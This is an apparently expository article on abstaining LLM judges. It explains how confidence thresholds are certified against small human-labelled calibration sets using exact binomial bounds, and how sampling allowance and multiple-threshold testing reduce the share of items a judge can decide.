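# Coverage lost by abstaining AI judges calibrated on small human-labeled sets

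## How an AI judge abstains and how its threshold is certified

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of other models. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, fill leaderboards and produce preference data for training new models, because paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. The task is usually pairwise, meaning the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Judges make a fair number of errors, and some are systematic. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes judges that favour an answer for its position in the prompt or its length.

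One remedy is to let the judge abstain. Classifiers that could abstain had existed for about 60 years when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to give deep neural networks that option with a guaranteed error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) did the same for AI judges. The judge answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The user checks that threshold against a modest number of human labels, so that the answers the judge gives will match people's at a rate the user has chosen.

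A few hundred labels give only a rough estimate of a judge's error rate. The user has to allow for the chance that the sample makes the judge look more accurate than it is, and so ends up with a stricter threshold than the judge's real accuracy requires. The judge then abstains on items it could have decided.

### A judge that may decline

Suppose a developer has answers from two versions of a chatbot to the same 100,000 user questions. For each pair of answers, the judge picks the better one and outputs a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The developer accepts the verdict if the confidence is at least 0.80. Below that, the judge abstains and the developer *escalates* the item, sending it to a stronger judge or to a person.

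The confidence score can be computed in several ways. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text, and uses the largest probability as the confidence. Jung and colleagues prompt a model to imitate several human annotators and measure how far the imitations agree. In *SCOPE*, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the score is computed from the average of the two results. The certificate described below works with any of these scores. As Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, the score only has to put the items in a sensible order, so a confidence of 0.80 does not have to mean that the judge is right 80% of the time. With a poor ordering, however, the judge answers fewer items, because it has to abstain on many it would have got right to avoid the ones it gets wrong.

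"Right" here means matching the human label, the answer that people preferred. Where several people have labelled the same pair, Jung and colleagues use the majority choice. Such labels are fallible. In a validation exercise for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, pairs of annotators who labelled the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time. Requiring a judge to match one annotator's labels on 90% of all those items would demand more agreement than the annotators had with each other. Abstention also helps here, because the items a judge declines tend to be the contentious ones. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five labels per item, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the items their system answered, against 82% on the items it declined.

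At a given threshold, the *coverage* of the developer's judge is the share of items on which it gives a verdict, and its *disagreement risk* is the share of those verdicts that differ from the human label. Other papers call disagreement risk selective risk or the false discovery rate. The developer chooses a *target risk*, α, which is the highest disagreement risk they will accept. With α = 0.10, at least nine in ten verdicts must match the human labels.

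Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs. There, the model returns a set of possible labels, and coverage is the chance that the set contains the true one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) shows that with n calibration items this chance lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with 500 items and α = 0.10 it falls between 90% and about 90.2%. The user therefore approximately sets conformal coverage by choosing α. An abstaining judge's coverage is the share of pairs on which it gives a verdict, which is an outcome and may be 95% or 5%. A method that returned the set "first answer or second answer" for every pair would have 100% coverage in the conformal sense without ever giving a verdict.

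### The risk–coverage curve

Loosening the threshold raises coverage by adding items the judge was less sure of. The *risk–coverage curve* plots the true disagreement risk at each level of coverage. Li and colleagues report enough counts to sketch this curve for JEV. Their data pool 1,850 pairwise comparisons with 3,000 verdicts on whether the evidence supplied with an answer supports it.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Items answered | Coverage | Disagreement with the label |
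|---|---|---|---|
| none (answer everything) | 4,850 | 100% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 4,636 | 95.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.9 | 3,744 | 77.2% | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 2,332 | 48.1% | 2.2% |

Someone who took these figures as exact and wanted α = 0.10 would set the threshold near 0.6 and get verdicts on almost 96% of the items. Disagreement risk is an average over everything the judge answers, which makes this more permissive than it sounds. The 892 items with confidence from 0.6 up to 0.9 have a disagreement rate of about 29%, and they still fit under a 10% target because the more confident verdicts are so much better. (Some of the disagreement is the labels' fault. Li and colleagues had a person recheck part of the evidence data, and of 26 items that both JEV and the stronger judge GPT-6 had "missed", 24 carried labels that the evidence did not support.)

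Risk does not always fall as confidence rises. On 200 free-form responses with no reference text to check against, JEV agreed with the labels only 53.5% of the time while its average confidence was 0.91, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. On such responses the curve is roughly flat, and abstaining does not reduce risk. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that the link between higher confidence and lower risk also breaks down as the number of candidate answers grows beyond two.

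### Certifying one threshold

The developer does not know the true curve and has to estimate it from a *calibration set*, a sample of items that people have labelled. A sample can make the judge look better than it is.

The simplest case is a sample with no errors. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports error rates for a small model's answers to 1,218 test prompts: 7.3% of all the answers were wrong, 2.6% of the most confident 80%, and none of the most confident 35%, which is 427 answers. The true error rate in that top group could still be above zero. If it were r, the chance of seeing no errors in 427 independent answers would be (1 − r)^427. That chance is 10% when r is about 0.54%, and it shrinks as r grows. If the cut-off had been fixed beforehand, 0.54% would therefore be an upper bound on the true rate with 90% confidence.

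The same reasoning handles samples that do contain errors. It gives the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who published it in 1934. The allowance for bad luck is the *error level*, written δ. If the judge answers n calibration items and disagrees with people on k of them, the upper bound is the value of r that solves

P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ k) = δ

where the left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer disagreements in n verdicts when the true risk is r. For any larger risk, a sample this good would turn up with probability below δ.

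For the chatbot developer the procedure goes like this.

1. Fix the threshold at 0.80, and set α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, before looking at any labels.
2. Draw 500 of the 100,000 pairs at random, have people label them, and run the judge on the same 500.
3. Count the pairs on which the judge's confidence reaches 0.80. Say there are 250.
4. Count the disagreements with the human label among those 250. Say there are 15, a rate of 6%.
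5. Compute the upper bound and accept the threshold if the bound is at most α.

If the true risk were 7%, the developer would see 15 or fewer disagreements about 32% of the time. That probability falls to 10% at a true risk of 8.4%, and to under 2% at a true risk of 10%. The bound is therefore about 0.084, which is below 0.10, so the threshold passes. Software can compute the bound directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, here 16 and 235.

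The threshold would have passed with up to 18 disagreements. With 19, the bound is just over 0.10 and the developer has to reject the threshold, even though the observed disagreement rate is only 7.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler general-purpose bound, gives 0.128 for 15 disagreements in 250, so a developer using it would reject a threshold that passes under the exact bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv call the exact bound the tightest possible in this setting, so any remaining caution at a single fixed threshold comes from the sample and the chosen δ, not the formula.

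The bound holds even though the number of items the judge answered, 250, is itself random. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove this by sorting every calibration item into one of three bins: declined, answered correctly, or answered wrongly. If the items are independent draws, then for any given number of answered items, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true risk at that threshold. The bound therefore holds for each possible number of answered items, and so it holds overall.

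α and δ are easy to confuse, especially when both are 0.10. The target α limits how many of the judge's verdicts may differ from what people would have said. At a coverage of about 50%, the judge decides about 50,000 of the developer's 100,000 pairs, and α allows about 5,000 of those verdicts to differ. The error level δ applies to the random draw of the calibration set. If a hundred developers each labeled their own random 500 pairs to test the same threshold, and its true risk was above 10%, on average no more than ten would certify it by mistake. The number is somewhat lower in practice because disagreements come in whole numbers. With 250 accepted items and a true risk of exactly 10%, the chance of passing is about 8%. This limit on how often developers certify a bad threshold is a *calibration-conditional* guarantee, whereas the guarantee in *SCOPE* holds only on average over calibration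 sets.

The certificate applies only to risk. The developer's 50% coverage is an estimate from 500 items, likely to be off by about two percentage points in either direction, and the procedure guarantees no minimum coverage. If the judge is weak or its confidence is uninformative, the threshold may fail certification.

The threshold also has to be fixed in advance, as in step 1. If a developer tries many thresholds on the same labels, or calibrates several judges in a row, a bad threshold is more likely to pass by luck, and the procedure needs extra protection against this.

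### What the certificate assumes

All of this assumes that the calibration items and future items are independent draws from the same distribution. In the running case, the developer ensures this by picking the 500 pairs at random from the 100,000. *SCOPE* and some related work require only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition which means that shuffling calibration and future items together would not change their joint distribution. Independence can fail without the developer noticing, for example if many of the 500 pairs came from the same few conversations. The judge's errors would then tend to cluster, and 250 accepted items would carry less information than the formula assumes.

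A change in the kind of item is the bigger danger, because the risk at a given threshold depends heavily on the items being judged. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV with a threshold of 0.9 had an error rate of 1.8% on RewardBench, a broad benchmark of ordinary preferences, and 5.7% on JudgeBench, which leans towards reasoning, mathematics and code. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers but keeps their content fixed, the error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately and 7.9% when the worse answer was. A developer who certified a threshold at α = 0.05 on pairs where the better answer is more elaborate, and then used it on pairs where the worse answer is, would end up well above the target error rate and could not tell from the judge's confidence.

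Milder shifts have done less damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. At every target they tried, more than 90% of 1,000 random splits still met the target. Badshah and colleagues tested a judge that searches the web when it is unsure. When they repeated the searches about three months later, most of the pages returned had changed, but average error rates stayed below target with the old thresholds. Both results are encouraging, but no theorem guarantees them, and neither experiment involved a change as adversarial as the one in RM-Bench. A developer whose new chatbot writes longer, more polished answers than the old one should label a fresh sample before relying on the old threshold.

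## How allowance for sampling error turns into lost coverage

With unlimited labels, a developer would know the judge's risk–coverage curve exactly and would loosen the threshold until the true disagreement risk reached the target α. The coverage at that point is the judge's *attainable coverage*. It depends on the judge, the items and α, but not on the number of labels. It is the solution to what *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the "bounded improvement" problem, which is to answer as many items as possible while keeping risk at or below a ceiling.

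With a few hundred labels, the developer instead gets *certified coverage*, the coverage at the threshold that the calibration set certifies. The *coverage gap* is attainable coverage minus certified coverage. If a judge could have answered 50% of items but the labels certify only 36%, the gap is 14 percentage points. Out of every 10,000 items, the developer escalates 1,400 that the judge could have answered.

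Yu and Liu (2026) build the same distinction into a theorem in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*. One of their guarantees compares the certified system with an ideal system chosen with full knowledge of the data. The ideal system's true risk must be below the target α by a margin that depends on the sample size. If the margin is as large as α, the guarantee is empty, and Yu and Liu acknowledge that this happens at the main settings they report.

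### From a margin in risk to a gap in coverage

A threshold passes only if the upper bound on its risk is at most α, so the observed disagreement rate must be below α. The required gap depends on the number of accepted items. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates the exact bound for δ = 0.10. At an observed rate of 10%, the bound is 15.0% for 10 disagreements in 100 items and 13.3% for 20 in 200. Five disagreements in 100 give a bound of 9.1%, which would pass a 10% target.

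A normal approximation turns this into a formula. Let n be the number of labels and c the coverage at some threshold, so that about nc calibration items clear it. Only those items carry information about the risk. If the true risk were exactly α, the observed rate would scatter around α with a standard deviation of √(α(1−α)/(nc)). The test passes only samples so good that they would turn up with probability δ or less in that situation. The observed rate therefore has to be no higher than

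α − z·√(α(1−α)/(nc))

where z is the normal quantile for 1 − δ, about 1.28 for δ = 0.10 and 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The subtracted term is the margin.

In a typical calibration set the observed rate is close to the true risk R(c). The loosest threshold that a typical set certifies is therefore the one where

R(c) = α − z·√(α(1−α)/(nc))

Close to the attainable coverage the curve is nearly a straight line. Moving down that line by the margin means giving up coverage equal to the margin divided by the slope, so

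gap ≈ z·√(α(1−α)/(n·c)) ÷ slope

Here c is the attainable coverage, and the slope is the rise in risk per unit of coverage at c. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

The formula slightly underestimates the lost coverage because it computes the margin at the attainable coverage, while the threshold that passes accepts fewer items and so has a wider margin. This error is large with small samples, where it is better to solve the previous equation directly. The normal approximation is also slightly too lenient. With 250 accepted items and α = δ = 0.10, it allows 18.9 disagreements, while the exact test allows 18. *SIFT* (2026), which certifies a detector of unfaithful reasoning in language models, says that a result based on a normal approximation should be called asymptotic, not a finite-sample guarantee. The gap formula is adequate for forecasting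 how much coverage a developer will lose, but certifying a threshold requires the exact bound.

### Why two points of risk can cost ten points of coverage

With a slope of 0.2, a margin of two percentage points reduces coverage by ten points. The loss is so much larger than the margin because disagreement risk is an average.

Suppose the judge gives verdicts on 5,000 of 10,000 items and 500 of those verdicts disagree with people, a rate of 10%. The developer needs 8%. The accepted items nearest the threshold have the highest disagreement rate, say 18%. Dropping 1,000 of these items removes 180 disagreements and leaves 320 in 4,000, which is 8%. Coverage falls from 50% to 40%, and people would have agreed with the judge on 820 of the 1,000 dropped items.

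In general, the slope at coverage c is (e − R(c))/c, where e is the disagreement rate of the items right at the threshold. The curve is steep when the judge's mistakes are concentrated in the items just above the threshold. If the judge did no better than a coin toss on those items (e = 50%), the slope at 50% coverage and 10% risk would be 0.8, and lowering the risk by the two points would reduce coverage by only 2.5 points. If e were 12%, barely worse than the average, the slope would be 0.04. Extrapolating from that slope, the same reduction in risk would eliminate all 50 points of coverage.

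Published figures suggest that slopes around 0.2 are ordinary. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on one group of chatbots and tested on another, average disagreement was 14.8% at 55.4% coverage and 9.9% at 31.8% coverage, a slope of about 0.21. The JEV counts in the previous section give a slope of about 0.25 between 77% and 96% coverage. JEV's attainable coverage at a 10% target is nearly 96%, but with this slope and δ = 0.10, a typical set of 500 labels would certify only about 89%.

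Other curves are flatter. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B as a judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The judge covered 54.3% of items at a 10% risk target and 7.2% at a 5% target. On average over that range, lowering risk by two points reduced coverage by about 19 points. This estimate is rough because it treats each target as the judge's actual risk, and the two may differ noticeably near 7% coverage. Raising the target from 10% to 15% added 25 points of coverage, again a slope of 0.2.

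### One judge at five label counts

Suppose a judge's true disagreement risk at coverage c is R(c) = 0.2c. It disagrees with people on 20% of all items, 10% of its most confident half, and 2% of its most confident tenth. With α = 0.10, its attainable coverage is 50%. Let δ = 0.10 as well.

For this judge the condition for passing becomes

0.2c = 0.10 − 1.2816·√(0.09/(nc))

The left side is the expected disagreement rate among accepted items, and the right side is the highest rate that passes. For each n, the table gives the largest c that solves the equation, along with the result of the short gap formula. The table assumes that the developer tests only one threshold, fixed in advance, and that it happens to be the right one.

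| Labels | Certified coverage | Coverage by the short formula | True risk at the certified threshold | Escalations per 10,000 items | Escalations beyond the unavoidable 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17.6% | 30.8% | 3.5% | 8,240 | 3,240 |
| 500 | 35.6% | 37.8% | 7.1% | 6,440 | 1,440 |
| 1,000 | 40.4% | 41.4% | 8.1% | 5,960 | 960 |
| 2,000 | 43.5% | 43.9% | 8.7% | 5,650 | 650 |
| 5,000 | 46.0% | 46.2% | 9.2% | 5,400 | 400 |
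| Unlimited | 50.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5,000 | 0 |

At 500 labels, about 178 calibration items clear the threshold. At a true risk of 7.1%, the expected number of disagreements among them is 12.7, which is also the limit under the normal approximation. The exact test allows 12, and the chance of 12 or fewer disagreements among 178 items is almost exactly one half. "Certified coverage" in the table therefore means the coverage at which the odds of passing are about even, and individual calibration sets will yield higher or lower coverage.

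At 500 labels, the developer needlessly escalates 1,440 of every 10,000 items. The judge would have got about 250 of these wrong, so the real loss is about 1,190 correct verdicts.

The row for 200 labels is close to the minimum at which the equation has a solution. Tightening the threshold lowers the judge's risk, but it also reduces the number of accepted items, which widens the margin. The best compromise for this judge is at a coverage of one sixth, and with 199 labels the equation has no solution even there. The exact test is slightly stricter because it counts disagreements in whole numbers, and no threshold brings the expected number within what the test allows. The test allows one disagreement once 38 items clear the threshold, but the expected number at that coverage is 1.4. It allows two once 52 items clear it, when the expected number is 2.7.

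Some developers with 200 labels will still get a certificate. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) notes that certifying a 10% target at δ = 0.10 takes at least 22 error-free answers. A threshold that accepts 22 of the 200 items has 11% coverage and a true risk of 2.2%, so the chance of seeing no disagreements among those 22 is about 61%. If there are none, the developer would have a valid certificate but would escalate 8,900 of every 10,000 items, even though the judge could have handled half of them.

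This problem is minor for researchers who calibrate on large existing datasets. *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats abstaining classifiers as one case of a general method, demonstrates the method on ImageNet, a photo collection, with 5,000 calibration images, a 15% target and δ = 0.10. With that many images, the margin is under one percentage point whenever coverage is above 50%. A developer who has to pay people to compare chatbot answers will rarely have 5,000 labels for each judge and task.

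### Coverage measured at several label counts

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues measured how certified coverage grows with the size of the calibration set. Their judge in this experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B with web search, decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. They calibrated on 10% to 75% of the 2,000 items in each dataset, with δ = 0.05, and averaged the results over random splits. Another model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, but the certificate is calculated the same way with human labels.

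| Calibration labels | TriviaQA, α = 0.10 | TriviaQA, α = 0.20 | HotpotQA, α = 0.10 | HotpotQA, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 96% | 3% | 25% |
| 500 | 54% | 99% | 4% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 4% | 49% |
| 1,500 | 66% | 100% | 4% | 53% |

Badshah and colleagues describe coverage on TriviaQA as stable across these sizes, which is fair at a 20% target, where the judge easily meets the target. At a 10% target, coverage differs by 28 points between 200 and 1,500 labels. On HotpotQA, whose questions are harder for this judge, coverage at a 10% target stays at 3% or 4% however many labels there are, so the low coverage probably comes from the judge and its confidence score rather than the sample.

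On TriviaQA with 1,000 labels and a 10% target, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was 8%, 2 points below the target. This gap matches the 2.0-point margin that the formula gives for the roughly 630 calibration items that cleared the thresholds.

The same approximation can also be used to predict a row of the table. At a 5% target the judge covered 12% of TriviaQA items with 3% errors, and at a 10% target it covered 63% with 8% errors. A straight line through those two points, put into the equation for a typical calibration set, gives certified coverage of about 52% at 500 labels, close to the measured 54%. The published error rates are rounded to whole percentage points, so some of that closeness is luck. The prediction fails at 200 labels, where the equation gives no certified coverage for a typical set but average coverage was 38%. The average includes splits that certified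 coverage by luck, and the developers made such luck more likely by picking the best of many threshold pairs without correcting for the search.

δ works through z, and the gap depends on z and n only through z/√n. Moving δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises z from 1.645 to 2.326, a factor of 1.41, so it should cost about as much coverage as throwing away half the labels. Badshah and colleagues ran both variations. On TriviaQA at a 10% target, going from δ = 0.05 to 0.01 with 1,000 labels took coverage from 63% to 53%, and halving the labels took it to 54%. On HotpotQA at a 15% target the two changes took coverage from 49% to 37% and 41%.

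### A judge that is already good enough

The gap formula assumes that the curve crosses the target. Some judges meet the target on every item, and they can lose coverage too.

Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 9% of all items and the target is at most 10%. It doesn't need to abstain, so its attainable coverage is 100%. The developer labels 500 items and tests a threshold that accepts everything. The exact test at δ = 0.10 permits at most 40 disagreements. (It doesn't permit 41, because a judge with a disagreement rate of exactly 10% would produce 41 or fewer with probability 0.1001.) The expected number of disagreements is 45, and the probability of seeing 40 or fewer is only 24%. About three in four developers would therefore fail to certify the judge at full coverage, even though it meets the target there.

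The judge has one percentage point to spare, but the allowance for sampling error at 500 labels is 1.7 points. The developer would need about 1,500 labels for an even chance of passing and about 5,600 for a 90% chance.

How much coverage is lost after a failure depends on the confidence score. If risk falls in proportion to coverage, so that R(c) = 0.09c, a typical set of 500 labels certifies about 91% coverage, and the developer loses only nine percentage points. If the score is uninformative and risk is 9% at every threshold, tightening the threshold makes passing less likely, because it shrinks the accepted sample without lowering the risk. A threshold that accepts half the items passes only about 19% of the time. Most developers with such a judge would be unable to certify any threshold and would escalate every item.

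A judge whose error rate is well below the limit passes the exact test easily, but a looser bound can still reduce its coverage. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a predictor with a 3% error rate on the MASSIVE dataset. Using Hoeffding's inequality at α = δ = 0.10, its guaranteed coverage was 62% with 150 labels and 94% with 549. At 150 labels, Hoeffding's inequality adds nearly nine points for sampling error, more than the seven points between the predictor's error rate and the 10% limit. The exact test allows nine errors in 150, and a predictor with a 3% error rate would make no more than that about 98% of the time. Most of the 38-point shortfall from full coverage at 150 labels therefore seems to come from the choice of bound, unlike the coverage lost by the 9% judge.

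### Whether the gap is waste

A user who asked for 10% disagreement might reasonably object to this allowance for sampling error. With 500 labels, the judge with R(c) = 0.2c runs at 7.1% disagreement and escalates 1,440 more items per 10,000 than the 10% target requires.

The user can't tell that the judge's true risk is 7.1% without knowing the curve. The user has only a count of disagreements, and judges of quite different quality can produce the same count. Suppose 250 calibration items clear the threshold and the user accepts any judge with an observed rate of 10% or lower, meaning 25 disagreements or fewer. A judge whose true risk there is 12% would be accepted about 19% of the time, and one at 11% about 35% of the time. The exact test, which allows at most 18 disagreements, would accept them about 1% and 3% of the time. It also rejects many judges whose true risk is acceptable, and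 the user can't tell from the labels which ones those are.

Jung and colleagues tested a baseline with no margin for sampling error. It used the loosest threshold whose observed disagreement on 500 labels was under the target. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, it met a 90% agreement target on held-out summaries in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits, and an 85% target on chatbot conversations in 54.4%. One should expect a success rate of about half, since when observed disagreement is right at the target, true disagreement is as likely to be over it as under.

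*SCOPE* has a similar baseline, calibrated on 1,000 labels with a 10% target. The baseline's average error rate on test items was above 10% for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. The excess was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, but in three cases it was between 1.4 and 2.4 points. These are averages over 1,000 splits, so individual users would often have had higher error rates.

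*Certified by Abstention* (2026), a study of models that check chains of reasoning, tried two modern alternatives to the exact test, and neither gave higher coverage from the same labels in any of 21 settings. The paper also notes that, at a threshold fixed in advance, no non-randomized test that is equally strict with bad thresholds passes good ones more often than the exact test does. It attributes the avoidable loss to the correction for searching a grid of thresholds. Rounding to whole disagreements makes the exact test slightly stricter than δ requires, but only by a fraction of one disagreement.

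The user also cannot easily find out afterwards whether the caution was needed. *Certified by Abstention* uses simulated scores, with 20,000 calibration draws per setting, because real test sets are too small to show whether a given certificate is wrong. A user with enough labels to measure the judge's risk to within one percentage point could have used them for calibration and had a smaller gap.

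The objection is stronger when applied to δ. Statistics can't determine whether a 10% chance of certifying a bad threshold is acceptable. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c and 500 labels, typical certified coverage is 41% at δ = 0.20, 36% at δ = 0.10, and 30% at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.01, a developer typically can't certify any coverage with 500 labels and would need about 660 to do so. A δ of 0.20 may be acceptable for ranking chatbots for internal use, but it may be too high for filtering the training data of a model that millions of people will use. A developer who raises δ after a failed test no longer has the protection that δ describes.

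## Testing many thresholds and several judges on the same labels

The coverage figures so far mostly assume that a developer tests one threshold, fixed in advance, that happens to be the right one. In practice, developers don't know the right threshold, so they try many, and some also calibrate several judges on the same labels. Both practices require extra protection against passing by chance, and that protection reduces coverage.

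A single test at δ = 0.10 gives a bad threshold up to a 10% chance of passing. If a developer ran ten independent tests on ten bad thresholds, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Tests on one calibration set are not independent, because a looser threshold accepts everything a stricter one does, so the real figure is lower, but still above δ. For example, suppose a judge has a useless confidence score and a disagreement risk just over 10% at every threshold. A developer who tests a threshold that accepts the 22 most confident calibration items, and then one that accepts the 250 most confident, will certify at least one of them about 16% of the time.

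### Splitting the error level

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N thresholds at error level δ/N. The chance that any threshold passes by mistake is then at most δ, however much the tests overlap. But as N grows, a threshold must accept more labeled items to pass. A threshold that accepts n items with no disagreements passes only if (1 − α)^n is at most the test's error level. With α = 0.10, the minimum n is 22 at an error level of 0.10, and 88 if the developer splits that 0.10 among the 1,001 thresholds that *Learn then Test* uses for its image classifier.

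Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, selection with guaranteed risk, needs far fewer tests. It runs a binary search that starts with the threshold accepting half the calibration items, then moves to a looser threshold after a pass or a stricter one after a failure. With m labels, the search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, and each test gets an equal share of δ. For 500 labels and a δ of 0.1, that is nine tests at about 0.011 each.

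Nine thresholds are still a lot for a small calibration set. For the earlier judge with R(c) = 0.2c, a 10% target and 500 labels, the search starts with the 250 most confident items, where the true risk is 10%, and almost always fails. It then moves to the top 125, where the test allows four disagreements but the expected number is about six, so only a quarter of developers pass. The rest move to the top 63, where the test allows one disagreement and the expected number is 1.6. Those who fail again cannot certify any coverage, because the next threshold accepts only 32 items, and at this error level a threshold needs at least 43 to pass even with no disagreements. About 57% of developers certify coverage of 12.6% or more. A developer who tested only the right threshold would have had an even chance of certifying 36% coverage.

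In the gap formula, splitting δ = 0.10 nine ways raises z from 1.28 to 2.29, which reduces coverage about as much as discarding two thirds of the labels. This mattered little for Geifman and El-Yaniv because they used about 5,000 labels to calibrate a classifier of small photographs. With a 2% target and δ = 0.001, their search found a threshold with an observed error rate of 1.6%, and coverage on test images was 85%.

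The proof treats each tested threshold as fixed, although the search chooses it based on earlier results. This is harmless if risk only rises as the threshold loosens. Once a good threshold fails, the search visits only stricter ones, which are also good. A bad threshold can therefore pass only if every earlier test gave the right answer, so the δ/9 shares need to cover only that one sequence of tests. The argument has a gap if the confidence score orders items badly.

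### Fixed-sequence testing

Fixed-sequence testing avoids splitting δ. The developer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before seeing any labels, tests each one in that order at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The developer then certifies the last threshold that passed.

This works because of the stopping rule. To certify any bad threshold, the developer would have to pass the first bad one in the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. This is true even if risk goes up and down along the list. A poor order reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds as long as the developer doesn't use the labels to choose the order. *Learn then Test* found that fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni in its experiments, and Jung and colleagues chose it for their judges for the same reason.

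One way it loses coverage is that the strictest thresholds may accept too few items to pass. If the first threshold accepts ten items, it fails even when the judge got all ten right, and the search ends. The table gives the fewest items a threshold must accept to pass when the judge gets them all right. The last two columns apply to developers who divide δ among several judges, as described below.

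| Target risk α | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.10 split between two judges | δ = 0.10 split among three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 29 | 33 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 14 | 16 |

The search therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts enough items. *Learn then Test* drops thresholds that accept fewer than 25. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of models that choose among options supplied by the caller, skips every threshold that would fail even with no errors among the accepted items. Jung and colleagues' published rule has no such exemption and requires every threshold above the chosen one to pass, so an implementation has to pick a sensible starting point. Some judges accept enough items even at their strictest threshold. JEV, for example, reports a confidence of 1.0 on about 48% of items, so its strictest threshold would accept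 around 240 of 500 calibration items.

Chance errors near the start of the search can also reduce coverage. Suppose the developer of the R(c) = 0.2c judge begins with the 22 most confident verdicts and then loosens the threshold one item at a time. A single error among those 22 ends the search, which happens about 18% of the time. A first error anywhere from item 23 to item 37 also ends it, because the test needs 38 accepted items to pass with one error. More than 40% of developers would see at least one error in the first 37 items and finish with coverage of about 7% or less. Most of them would have passed comfortably if they had gone straight to a looser threshold.

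The table compares several ways for this developer to certify the top 104 items, a coverage of about 21%. The true risk among these items is about 4%, and the test at the full δ allows up to six disagreements.

| Thresholds tested, by number of items accepted | Chance of certifying at least 21% coverage |
|---|---|
| 104 only | 85% |
| 65, then 104 | 81% |
| Every item from 65 upward | 66% |
| Every item from 22 upward | 41% |
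| 104 only, at δ/9 | 36% |

Testing fewer thresholds and starting later makes an early stop much less likely. But the developer can only certify a threshold on the list, so with a coarse list they may have to settle for one noticeably stricter than the labels would support. The developer can choose the list without human labels by running the judge on a few thousand unlabelled pairs and seeing which confidence values give coverage of 13%, 21% and so on.

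*Learn then Test* also offers a version with several starting points, which shares δ among them. If the search from one start stops at a threshold that fails its test, the search from another may still succeed. With two starting points at δ = 0.10, each test runs at 0.05, and the zero-error minimum for a 10% target rises from 22 to 29 labels.

### Searching without stopping

A developer could keep testing thresholds after an early failure. Brom tested this with JEV and an open-weight model, Laya, using a rule that checks every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. The rule also uses a slightly more lenient bound. It decided more items on average than *Learn then Test* with a fixed sequence in 128 of 190 evaluations, and it never decided fewer.

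The extra coverage from continuing past a failure comes without the fixed sequence's guarantee. Brom proves that, if both searches use the exact binomial test, the looser one certifies a bad threshold with probability at most δ plus the probability that the two searches disagree. The developer can run both on their own labels. If both return the same threshold, continuing past a failure added no coverage, and the fixed sequence certifies that threshold too. If they differ, the extra coverage falls outside the guarantee. The developer can estimate how often the searches disagree by resampling the labels, but the estimate has no finite-sample guarantee.

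Another approach is to prove a bound that covers all the thresholds at once. *Learn then Test* reports that one such bound performed poorly because it solves a harder problem than the user needs to solve. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, give a more efficient version. They tie the errors at all candidate thresholds to a single random process, a martingale, and compute exactly how likely that process is to cross a limit. The developer can then search every pair of thresholds, in any order, without correcting for the number of pairs. In their tests on recidivism and credit-default data, the method classified substantially more cases than *Learn then Test*.

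Their guarantee, however, limits a different error: the error rate among decided cases within each true class. For a pairwise judge, this would mean one limit for pairs where people preferred the first answer and another for pairs where they preferred the second. A judge that meets α in both groups also meets it overall, because the overall disagreement risk is a weighted average of the two. But this is stricter than the user asked for, and with answers in random order each group would have only about half the labels. It is not known whether the method would increase a judge's coverage at a few hundred labels.

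### How Cascaded Selective Evaluation calibrates three judges

In Jung and colleagues' Cascaded Selective Evaluation, a cheap judge evaluates each item first and passes those on which it has low confidence to a stronger judge. Their main version runs from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, usually calibrated with 500 labels and δ = 0.10.

1. Divide δ by the number of judges. With three judges, each gets an error level of about 0.033.
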